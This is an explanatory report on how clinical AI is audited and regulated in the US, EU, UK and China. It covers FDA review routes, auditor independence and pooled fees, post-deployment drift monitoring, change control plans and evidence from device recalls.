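Reading failure records and logs takes skilled people a long time, and an auditor who finds a fault may have no power to act on it. The bodies that examine clinical AI differ in who pays them, what they see and what they can do:

| Body | Who pays | What it sees | Does it publish? | Can it stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators, such as the FDA | Taxpayers, and developers through fees | The developer's file and test results | A summary of each authorized product | Yes |
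| European notified bodies | The developer | The developer's file and quality procedures | Certificates, but rarely the full assessment | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| Assurance laboratories | The developer or hospital that orders a test | The system's output on the laboratory's data | Usually only if the customer agrees | No |
| Accreditors | The organization under review | Policies, records and staff | Who has passed | Only indirectly, by withholding accreditation |
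| Hospital committees | The hospital | The developer's documents and local data | Rarely | Yes, in their own hospital |
| University groups | Research funders and universities | Whatever data they can obtain | Usually | No |
| Journalists and campaigners | Readers, advertisers and donors | Public records, leaks and interviews | Yes | No, except through publicity |

A hospital committee can have both local patients' data and the power to switch a system off. But it belongs to the organization that bought the software, so it may be reluctant to call the purchase a mistake. University groups have more freedom, and they produced much of the best evidence on racial bias and missed sepsis cases. However, they study products for which they can get data, so they never examine most products.

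Campaigners can reveal checks that a public body kept private. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in six states, and released them in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months, without telling the public. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers approved about 58% of the rest, bringing total approvals to 84%. The requests that only the reviewers approved were not necessarily all software errors, since the software may have been right to pass doubtful cases to a person.

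### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how much evidence a developer must provide. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes to market.

Most AI devices carry moderate risk and reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The developer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The FDA compares the two products' intended use, technology and test results.

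The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that are too new in kind to have a predicate. After a study of 900 patients, the FDA used this route in 2018 to authorize IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. Later products could then use IDx-DR as their predicate.

High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the developer to provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Few AI products have gone through this process.

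One weakness of the 510(k) route is that it compares a new product with a predicate, so the result depends partly on how good the predicate was. If each new product were two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth new product would be ten points less sensitive than the original predicate. FDA reviewers see the test results and could stop such a decline, but the law doesn't require them to assess whether patients do better with the product than without it.

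FDA reviewers do find problems in developers' tests. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a petition from Harrison.ai, which makes the chest x-ray software that hospitals tested silently in Greater Manchester. It asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Developers would have assessed the risks of their own products and planned how to monitor them after launch.

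The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, after looking at every product it had cleared over several years in one category of image-reading software. It had put every application on hold at some point, each time partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of the developers already had clearance for a similar product. This is good evidence that experience doesn't guarantee adequate testing, although the FDA chose the category and a hold may only mean that reviewers wanted more information.

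The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would easily notice errors. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the radiologist often can't tell without a biopsy whether the mark is right.

The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorized a generative AI device by June 2026. In March, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. That status speeds up the review but doesn't permit the company to sell the product.

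### Decision support that escapes FDA review

Much of the software that advises clinicians never goes through any of these routes. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, list four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

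- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

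The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2022. Critics of the earlier version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions not in the law and held back useful software, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains.

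The new version is more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third condition, because the clinician has no options to choose from. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

Small differences in a product can therefore determine whether the FDA reviews it. In Faruq and Deoras's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid review. If it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it is a device the agency intends to regulate. Software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can also avoid review, but not if it works from the image itself.

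Urgent predictions are treated differently because of automation bias. Faruq and Deoras say that people with little time are more likely to rely on the software because they can't properly consider other information. This is sensible, but clinicians can also accept wrong advice when they aren't in a hurry. The exemption depends on what the developer intends clinicians to do, and the developer doesn't have to show that clinicians check the recommendations.

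An alert for sepsis or stroke remains a medical device under the FDA's guidance. But the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA hasn't necessarily reviewed the products it lists as examples. The agency authorized the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in April 2024, years after hospitals started using Epic's model.

### The end of the federal label

A separate federal rule filled part of this gap for software inside health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and certified systems supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023). From January 2025, a certified system that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about it, including who built and paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would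 monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

ONC has now abolished both requirements. Most of the new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on December 28, 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The original proposal would have removed 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the AI label.

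ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but says the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, some with the same argument.

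The loss also affects outside auditors, who may no longer be able to find out what a system was trained to predict. Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they do so and ask for the information again whenever the developer updates the model.

Some of the same information may also remain available because of the FDA's guidance. For software to meet the fourth condition for exemption, the agency recommends that developers describe the data they relied on and the results of clinical validation. But a developer that considers its software exempt doesn't submit an application, so the FDA may never check whether the description exists or is accurate.

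The rules against discrimination require hospitals and other organizations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from the tools they use. These rules don't replace the label either, and a hospital could find such efforts harder when the developer no longer has to tell it how the tool was built.

### Assurance laboratories

In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI proposed a national network of laboratories that would test clinical AI. Their article in the medical journal *JAMA* had co-authors from the FDA and ONC. Large medical centers would run some of the laboratories and test products on their own patients' data, which most developers lack. A hospital could then see how a system performed on patients like its own before buying it.

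Such laboratories could have found faults that a reviewer reading the developer's file would miss, and together they could have supplied enough patients to compare small groups.

The coalition's members included Microsoft, Google and leading hospital systems, and some members develop AI products themselves. In 2024, Republican members of Congress argued that the FDA might give large companies power over their smaller competitors. The federal officials on the coalition's board left that year. The criticism grew stronger after the administration changed, and in October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said that the coalition did not speak for the government.

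The critics' concern about competition was reasonable. A hospital that sells its own sepsis model shouldn't be the only one testing a rival's, even if its staff are scrupulous. This is a reason to choose the laboratories more carefully, but it doesn't show that developers can test their products adequately without them.

The laboratories never received an official role in approving products. By 2025, the coalition was calling the organizations that offered such tests "assurance resource providers". Using them was voluntary, so a developer that expected a poor result could choose not to order a test.

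### URAC and the Joint Commission

The coalition's other main project has been guidance for hospitals, developed with the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 US healthcare organizations and programs. In September 2025, the two published seven elements of responsible AI use, covering governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, the reporting of safety events, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. They planned to follow these with detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification.

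The Joint Commission has considerable influence because hospitals can use its ordinary accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions for payment. But a hospital can ignore the commission's AI guidance without losing that accreditation.

URAC, another US accreditor, launched an AI program in the same month, with one track for developers and another for organizations that use AI. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes going through the process and presents it as a way to ensure trustworthy governance of AI in healthcare work and decisions. Such accounts can help other applicants prepare, but an organization that has paid for accreditation has a reason to praise it.

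Both programs mostly examine an organization's procedures rather than a model's outputs. An assessor might ask whether a hospital has a committee that approves AI tools, whether it tests them on local patients and who responds when performance falls. The assessor doesn't usually use patient records to calculate how many cases the model missed in each ethnic group.

A hospital with a policy, trained staff and a monitoring schedule could pass an accreditation visit on the day it starts using the hip fracture model that missed a quarter of fractures at Stanford. The visit would not reveal the model's fault, although staff would find it at their first check if the hospital's procedures work.

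Good procedures are still valuable, because no outside test can cover every later update or change in the patient population. Accreditation would be stronger if assessors chose one or two systems in use and asked the hospital for each one's recent results by patient group. If the hospital couldn't provide them, assessors would know that its policy wasn't working in practice.

### The European Union

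In the EU, notified bodies, rather than a central agency, assess medical devices and issue certificates. Most notified bodies are private companies, and developers choose one and pay its fees.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, which means its developer can't certify it alone. Some software that developers certified under the old rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if it meets certain conditions, so not every product on sale has had an outside assessment.

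Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Its developer must also meet the Act's requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The notified body is meant to check compliance with both these requirements and the ordinary device rules in a single assessment.

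The EU AI Act would give notified bodies much better access than most auditors have. They could examine the training, validation and test data where necessary, and run their own tests if the developer's didn't satisfy them. They could also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking it had proved insufficient. They would have to keep what they learned confidential, so a hospital might know that a product had passed without knowing how it performed on older patients.

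These powers are not yet in use for medical devices. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to them from August 2, 2027, but the digital omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date to August 2, 2028. It also moved the date for high-risk systems that the Act lists separately, including software that triages emergency patients, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until the high-risk requirements apply, notified bodies assess medical AI under device rules that contain few requirements specific to machine learning.

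The requirements could change again before they apply. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could add similar requirements to the device rules later. Supporters say the move would spare developers from overlapping laws, but it could also remove the notified bodies' new powers of access.

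### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still deciding how to regulate clinical AI. Its device rules come from older EU law, under which developers can certify some software themselves. In 2024 the agency started the AI Airlock, a program in which developers, regulators and the health service test difficult products together. The first products tested included software that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report and a service for monitoring AI in hospitals.

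The Airlock is meant to show the regulator which evidence to ask for. Taking part doesn't give a developer permission to sell its product. Developers that volunteer are probably more confident than those that don't.

In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend new rules. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, who co-wrote "The medical algorithmic audit" with Liu and colleagues. The commission's questions included how to monitor products after launch and how to divide responsibility between developers, hospitals and clinicians. The division of responsibility affects audits because an organization that isn't liable for a model's errors has less reason to pay someone to look for them.

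China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), asks developers for more detailed technical evidence. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) summarizes the agency's 2022 review guideline as a checklist. Developers must report false-negative and false-positive rates, robustness, and whether repeated tests give the same result, and describe how they collected and labeled the data. For imported software, they must also consider differences in race, disease patterns and clinical practice.

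If the model is a black box, the developer must analyze which factors affect its performance, such as the scanner or the type of disease. This analysis is similar to the subgroup testing in a medical algorithmic audit. The checklist also includes reports of stress tests and adversarial tests, but only "if applicable". These tests are not third-party tests, because the developer carries them out and the NMPA reviews the reports.

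The regulator publishes review summaries for only some products, so it is hard to tell how strictly it applies the guideline. Liu and Yu checked one summary, for software for detecting breast disease on ultrasound, and concluded that it largely met their list. Their account of the summary mentions subgroup results and repeat tests, but no stress or adversarial tests. One of them works at a research institute owned by a medical imaging company, and neither had access to the developer's full application.

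### When the audited company pays

Notified bodies, accreditors and commercial laboratories depend on fees from organizations they may have to criticize. Even an honest auditor may therefore give a regular customer the benefit of the doubt, or agree to a narrow audit that the product is likely to pass.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which did not reflect the risk of the mortgages behind the securities.

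A developer can greatly increase a faulty product's chance of passing an audit by trying several auditors. If the product has a 30% chance of passing any one audit, and the results are independent, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.7⁵). If the developer publishes only a pass, a hospital can't tell this product from one that would pass every time. Registering each audit before it begins would reveal the audits the developer didn't publish.

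The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system and said that the company deceived it. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The case shows how a company can pass an inspection of its procedures while selling a dangerous product, though it doesn't prove that fees influenced the auditor. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

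Auditors can also be too close to developers even when developers don't pay them directly. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators of general AI often share social circles and ideas about risk with the staff of the companies they examine. The same is probably true in medical AI, since the few clinicians who understand it well often develop it or advise companies.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

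Kalkar and colleagues want to stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from companies into a fund, assign an evaluator to each case and pay for the work. Companies and evaluators would have no role in running the fund.

A randomized trial provides strong evidence that this kind of system can work, although it tested audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report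 falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether random assignment, the central fund or the repeated measurements mattered most. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than measuring smoke again, because two competent auditors can disagree about which errors are serious. But the basic incentive is the same in both kinds of audit, and the trial found a large effect.

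Pooled fees already exist in other fields. Companies listed on US stock markets must by law fund the board that oversees their auditors. Drug companies pay fees toward the FDA's review of their products. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and vehicle makers, and keeps its research reviewers separate from these sponsors.

A pooled fund means an auditor no longer depends on one customer, but it still depends on the industry. If companies can leave the fund or threaten to stop contributing, they can still put pressure on the auditor. Mandatory fees set by a formula are therefore safer.

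Britain's financial regulator can order a bank to undergo a review by a "skilled person". The bank pays, but the regulator can choose the reviewer. A health regulator could use a similar power after a cluster of complaints about an AI product. This would cost less than auditing every product, though the regulator would usually act only after something had gone wrong.

Auditors also need to be checked. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing a random selection of audits, along with those that have serious consequences or attract credible complaints. An auditor that drew an unsupported conclusion would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and one that kept doing so could lose its official status. The proposal would also bar auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit, as US law bars financial auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients, and exclude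 evaluators who own shares in those companies.

A public body could also do the audits itself. It wouldn't need repeat business, and it could have legal powers to demand data. But governments can cut its budget or change its priorities, and it may struggle to match private salaries. The Medicare pilot also shows that public bodies don't always publish the problems they find.

Some US states have begun to build parts of an auditing system for AI in general. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators apply for an official designation, and a companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five evaluators. Neither California's designation law nor the Connecticut pilot requires hospitals or medical software companies to be audited. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but only of the largest AI developers and only for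 catastrophic risks.

### Small developers, large hospitals

The main argument against mandatory audits is that they would protect large developers, which they are meant to discipline, from smaller competitors. Much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on how many customers a developer has. If an audit costs $200,000, a start-up with ten hospital customers has to recover $20,000 from each. A developer with 731 hospital customers, the number using the second Epic Sepsis Model in August 2025, has to recover about $274 from each.

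A small developer also needs records from as many patients as a large one to test whether a system performs differently between groups. Large developers and teaching hospitals already have these records, while a start-up has to buy access to them, possibly from a competitor.

Established companies may also help write the standards, because they can afford to send staff to committees, and they may favor tests that suit their products. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the HTI-5 rule, makes a similar argument about certification in general. ONC expects lighter requirements to lower barriers for new developers and give hospitals and doctors more choice.

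Small hospitals face a similar problem. If the law required every hospital to audit every system locally, a teaching hospital could use its own data scientists, while a rural hospital would have to hire someone or do without the software. Its patients might then lose a useful tool.

These are serious objections to a single requirement for all products, but regulators can design audits to reduce the burden. The FDA already charges qualifying small businesses a quarter of the standard fee for a 510(k) review. A pooled fund could similarly base its fees on sales and pay for test data that any developer could use. Kalkar and colleagues would require independent evaluation only where the risk justified it, based on how severe and reversible the harm could be and whether existing oversight was sufficient. A tool that drafts appointment letters would not need the same audit as one that decides who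 sees a doctor first.

Removing requirements can also favor large organizations. Under the federal label, a developer had to write down the 31 facts once for all its customers. Now each hospital has to ask for them separately, and a large hospital system is more likely to get an answer. This saves the developer money but moves some of the work to hospitals that may be less able to do it.

A market without audits doesn't necessarily help start-ups. Hospitals that can't compare products on evidence may buy from a company they already know, or use whatever model comes with their record system, as many did with Epic's first sepsis model. A small developer with a better model would have benefited if both models had been required to undergo the same trusted test.

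## How long an audit result stays valid

An audit result applies to one version of a system, used for one purpose, at the kinds of site where the auditors tested it. The hip fracture model's sensitivity was about 20 percentage points lower at Stanford than in Adelaide. Even if a model stays at one hospital, its sensitivity could drop by a similar amount when the hospital replaces its x-ray machines.

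Some changes invalidate only part of a result. If a hospital raises an alert threshold, the audited sensitivity no longer applies, but the AUC still does. An auditor who kept every patient's score can quickly calculate the new figures. A retrained model needs a full new test, because it may make different errors even if its average accuracy stays the same.

| Change | What can go wrong | How to detect it |
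|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | New errors, or errors in different patients | Version log, then the sealed test set |
| A supplier alters the language model inside a product | Different advice, although the product's own version number is the same | Repeated runs of the sealed test set |
| The hospital installs a new scanner or record system | Unfamiliar images, or missing and delayed data | Input checks |
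| The hospital starts treating different patients | More missed cases or false alarms | Input checks, and calibration by patient group |
| Someone moves the threshold | More missed cases, or more alerts than staff can handle | Log of settings, and the daily number of alerts |
| Staff use the system beyond its intended use | Errors in kinds of patient that no test included | Usage logs by ward and type of patient |

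### Detecting a change

The simplest check is whether the hospital still runs the version the auditors tested. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform on which every model has a label listing its version, intended use, performance by patient group and date of last revalidation. Clinicians can't see a model's output unless the model has this label.

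A version log misses changes that nobody records, and a company that builds on another firm's language model may not know that the supplier has altered it. An auditor can find out by running the sealed test set again. Suppose the product made 40 errors on 400 cases at the audit and now makes 60, with 30 cases newly wrong and 10 newly right. A language model's answers vary between runs, but random variation should make about as many cases newly right as newly wrong. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 10 only about once in 450 reruns, so the model has probably become worse.

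Sealed cases stay the same, so they can't reveal a change in the hospital. Software can look for such changes by comparing new patients' data with data from the time of the audit. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing 34 measurements in records from two hospitals. In batches of 500 patients, the check flagged every batch from the second hospital and none of the new batches from the first. It was less reliable with smaller batches. A gradual change would also be harder to detect than an abrupt switch to another hospital's patients.

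Input checks can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. If a new drug halves the death rate, patients' test results on arrival may look the same as before while the model's predicted risks become twice as high as they should be. Tracking calibration, by comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths, can reveal this. But if a month's predictions add up to 120 deaths and only 90 patients die, the model may be overestimating risk, or doctors may have used its warnings to save 30 people.

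### When clinicians act on the alerts

Outcome monitoring becomes misleading once staff respond to a system's alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the system flags 200, including 80 of those 100.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff prevent 60 of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
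| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but its figures look much worse when staff use it well and would improve if staff started ignoring the alerts. An apparent sensitivity of 50% could also mean that the model had really declined. For example, the model might have flagged only 60 of the 100 cases, and staff might have prevented a third of those 60.

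One possible solution is to count only patients who received standard care, which *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses for a sepsis alert. But doctors don't choose at random whom to treat. If they treat the flagged patients who look sickest, a larger share of the remaining alerts will be false alarms. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that the usual accuracy measures will be biased unless analysts adjust for each patient's chance of treatment. Analysts can make this adjustment well only if the records show why doctors chose to treat.

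Randomly hiding some alerts, as in micro-randomization, would give the clearest answer, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and practical concerns can prevent this.

The problem is smaller for systems that read images, since treating a fracture doesn't remove it from the original x-ray, but confirming diagnoses is expensive. The same review describes how Coombs and colleagues used a language model to help supply provisional labels for monitoring an imaging system, while staff checked the cases where the two systems disagreed. This saves labor, but nobody would notice a mistake that both systems made.

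Because of these problems, a drop in monitored performance is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model has failed. Fosset and colleagues propose rules for when such a drop should lead to a formal study of the system's effect on patients.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

In the US, a developer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows an exception for changes described in a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews along with the original product. The FDA published its advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued it in August 2025.

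The plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the developer intends to make. The second explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it, and sets the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the risks and benefits of each change and of all of them together. If an update is on the list and passes the tests, the developer can release it without another review. If it fails and the developer can't resolve the problem, the developer should not release it.

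The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the developer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. An update that does both needs no new review. If the developer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, they would need a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

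One example is Fibresolve, software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original on a locked test set. The developer also had to check that the update performed no worse than the previous version in any subgroup assessed.

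Dabek and colleagues found these plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 28% of the plans, the public information lacked at least one of four recommended elements, such as how the developer would test changes or notify users.

In the EU, an update may require a new conformity assessment, so manufacturers often leave a model unchanged after launch. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the reform would introduce plans for later changes, but only for those the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. The AI Act already exempts predefined changes from a new assessment, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the developer must give about them.

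### Testing the plan itself

Permission to release an update doesn't make an earlier audit apply to the new version. But an outside auditor could test the change plan before deployment to see whether it would stop a bad update.

The main danger is a gradual decline in performance, which Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Suppose a plan accepts any update that, compared with the latest version, improves one measure and loses no more than two percentage points on another. If sensitivity starts at 90%, five updates could each add one point of specificity and lose two points of sensitivity. All five would pass, and sensitivity would fall to 80%.

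Comparing each update with the original version prevents this decline, but it could allow an update to undo earlier improvements. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original version and the previous one. Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass. If a developer proposes a worse version every month and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass within a year.

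In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that bio-creep regularly occurred under simple approval rules. Rules that limited errors across the whole series of updates reduced it and still approved most of the useful updates. Feng and colleagues assumed that the patient population stayed constant, though, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such limits on errors can fail when the population changes.

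An auditor can run a similar rehearsal with the developer's own rules by submitting a series of deliberately weakened models, including one that is worse only for a small group of patients, and counting how many pass. The auditor should also ask how often the developer will reuse the test cases, and should practice returning to the previous version of the model.

Rehearsing a model's updates can show whether the rules for approving them are strict enough. Afdideh and colleagues put a sepsis model through ten rounds of retraining, some with deliberately altered data. Under their rules, they sent one version for clinical review after its sensitivity fell by two points, and rejected another whose sensitivity fell to 43%. The rejected version still had an AUC of 0.91, so a plan that checked only AUC could have approved it. But their rules also allowed a version whose specificity had fallen from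 93.3% at the start to 85.6%, which would more than double the false alarms among patients without sepsis. The researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative, and an auditor who saw this result would ask for a stricter one.

### Acceptance tests and stopping thresholds

Even a well-tested update can fail at a particular hospital. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024) argue that hospitals should test AI tools on arrival, as they already do with imaging equipment. The hospital would first run the software on a reference dataset from the manufacturer and check that the results fall within stated limits, to confirm that it works as designed. The hospital would then test the software on local cases, with enough from each patient group, to find out whether it suits its own patients.

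These results become the baseline for later checks. Mahmood and colleagues recommend checking riskier tools more often and revalidating a tool after any workflow change that could affect its output. Their paper is a commentary and doesn't measure how many faults such a program would catch.

Before launch, the hospital should set limits for switching the system off, like those for a silent trial, and decide who can switch it off and how staff will work without it. These limits have to allow for chance. Suppose a system finds 85% of cases, and a hospital with 20 cases a month will stop it if it finds fewer than 15 in a month. Chance alone would trigger the rule in about 7% of months, giving a 57% chance of at least one unnecessary stop in a year. If the true sensitivity fell to 70%, the rule would still miss the problem in 42% of months.

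A sensible compromise is to use two thresholds. Staff would review individual cases after a poor month, and stop the system if the combined results of several months or hospitals were also poor. Some errors are serious enough to justify stopping the system without waiting for statistics.

### What recalls show

Recalls are one of the few public signs that a product has failed after reaching the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had recalls in FDA records. Those devices had 182 recalls in total, 79 of them (43%) within a year of clearance.

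The early peak remained in an analysis that allowed for how long each device had been on the market, so it isn't simply a result of many devices being new. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest this may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for sales.

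Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a less certain link between weak evidence and recalls. Among 903 devices, 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the recall rate, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Together, the two studies make the link plausible, but they don't show that better testing would have prevented the recalls.

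A recall means that someone found a fault the company had to correct, often with a software update. It doesn't show that the AI caused the fault or that the fault harmed a patient. In Ren and colleagues' study, 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware, and the problems reported most often for the recalled devices involved how people used them.

The absence of a recall is weak evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice a fault first. Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, reviewed 943 adverse event reports to the FDA and pointed out that a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event. A model could therefore get steadily worse without anyone having to report it.

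### More evidence first, or surveillance afterwards

Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective studies before clearance or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Abulibdeh and colleagues also want more evidence before products reach patients, but would leave the large outcome trial until after clearance.

Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, argue against heavier testing before launch, saying it would delay useful devices, duplicate the FDA's work and still miss faults that take time to appear. They would concentrate surveillance on devices that pose a medium or high risk and can give different outputs for the same input. Some of these devices would undergo the manufacturer's original tests again at lengthening intervals, while hospitals would monitor others in use and share summary results through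 a registry.

A shared registry would help to find rare faults, but the proposal's definition of unpredictability seems to leave out an important kind of failure, in which a consistent model fails at a new site. The hip fracture model would give the same output for the same x-ray every time, so repeating its original tests in Adelaide would never have revealed its failure at Stanford.

The plan also relies on companies and hospitals volunteering. Coleman and Pencina expect fear of lawsuits to persuade them. However, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. El Arab and colleagues report that the few published studies of live monitoring come mostly from radiology and rich countries.

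Both delay and early release can harm patients. Suppose 100 hospitals each see 20 cases of a disease a month. If new software causes doctors to miss an extra 10% of cases, they will miss 200 more every month until surveillance detects the problem. If the software would instead have helped them find an extra 10%, they will miss 200 cases they could have found in each month of delay. The argument for early release therefore depends on how likely a new product is to help, which is hard to judge when so few products have had trials.

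Temporary clearance could reduce both harms, but only if the FDA were willing to withdraw products that hospitals relied on. The agency has eased the rules for some decision-support software, but its planned frameworks for evaluating real-world performance are "yet to come", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*.
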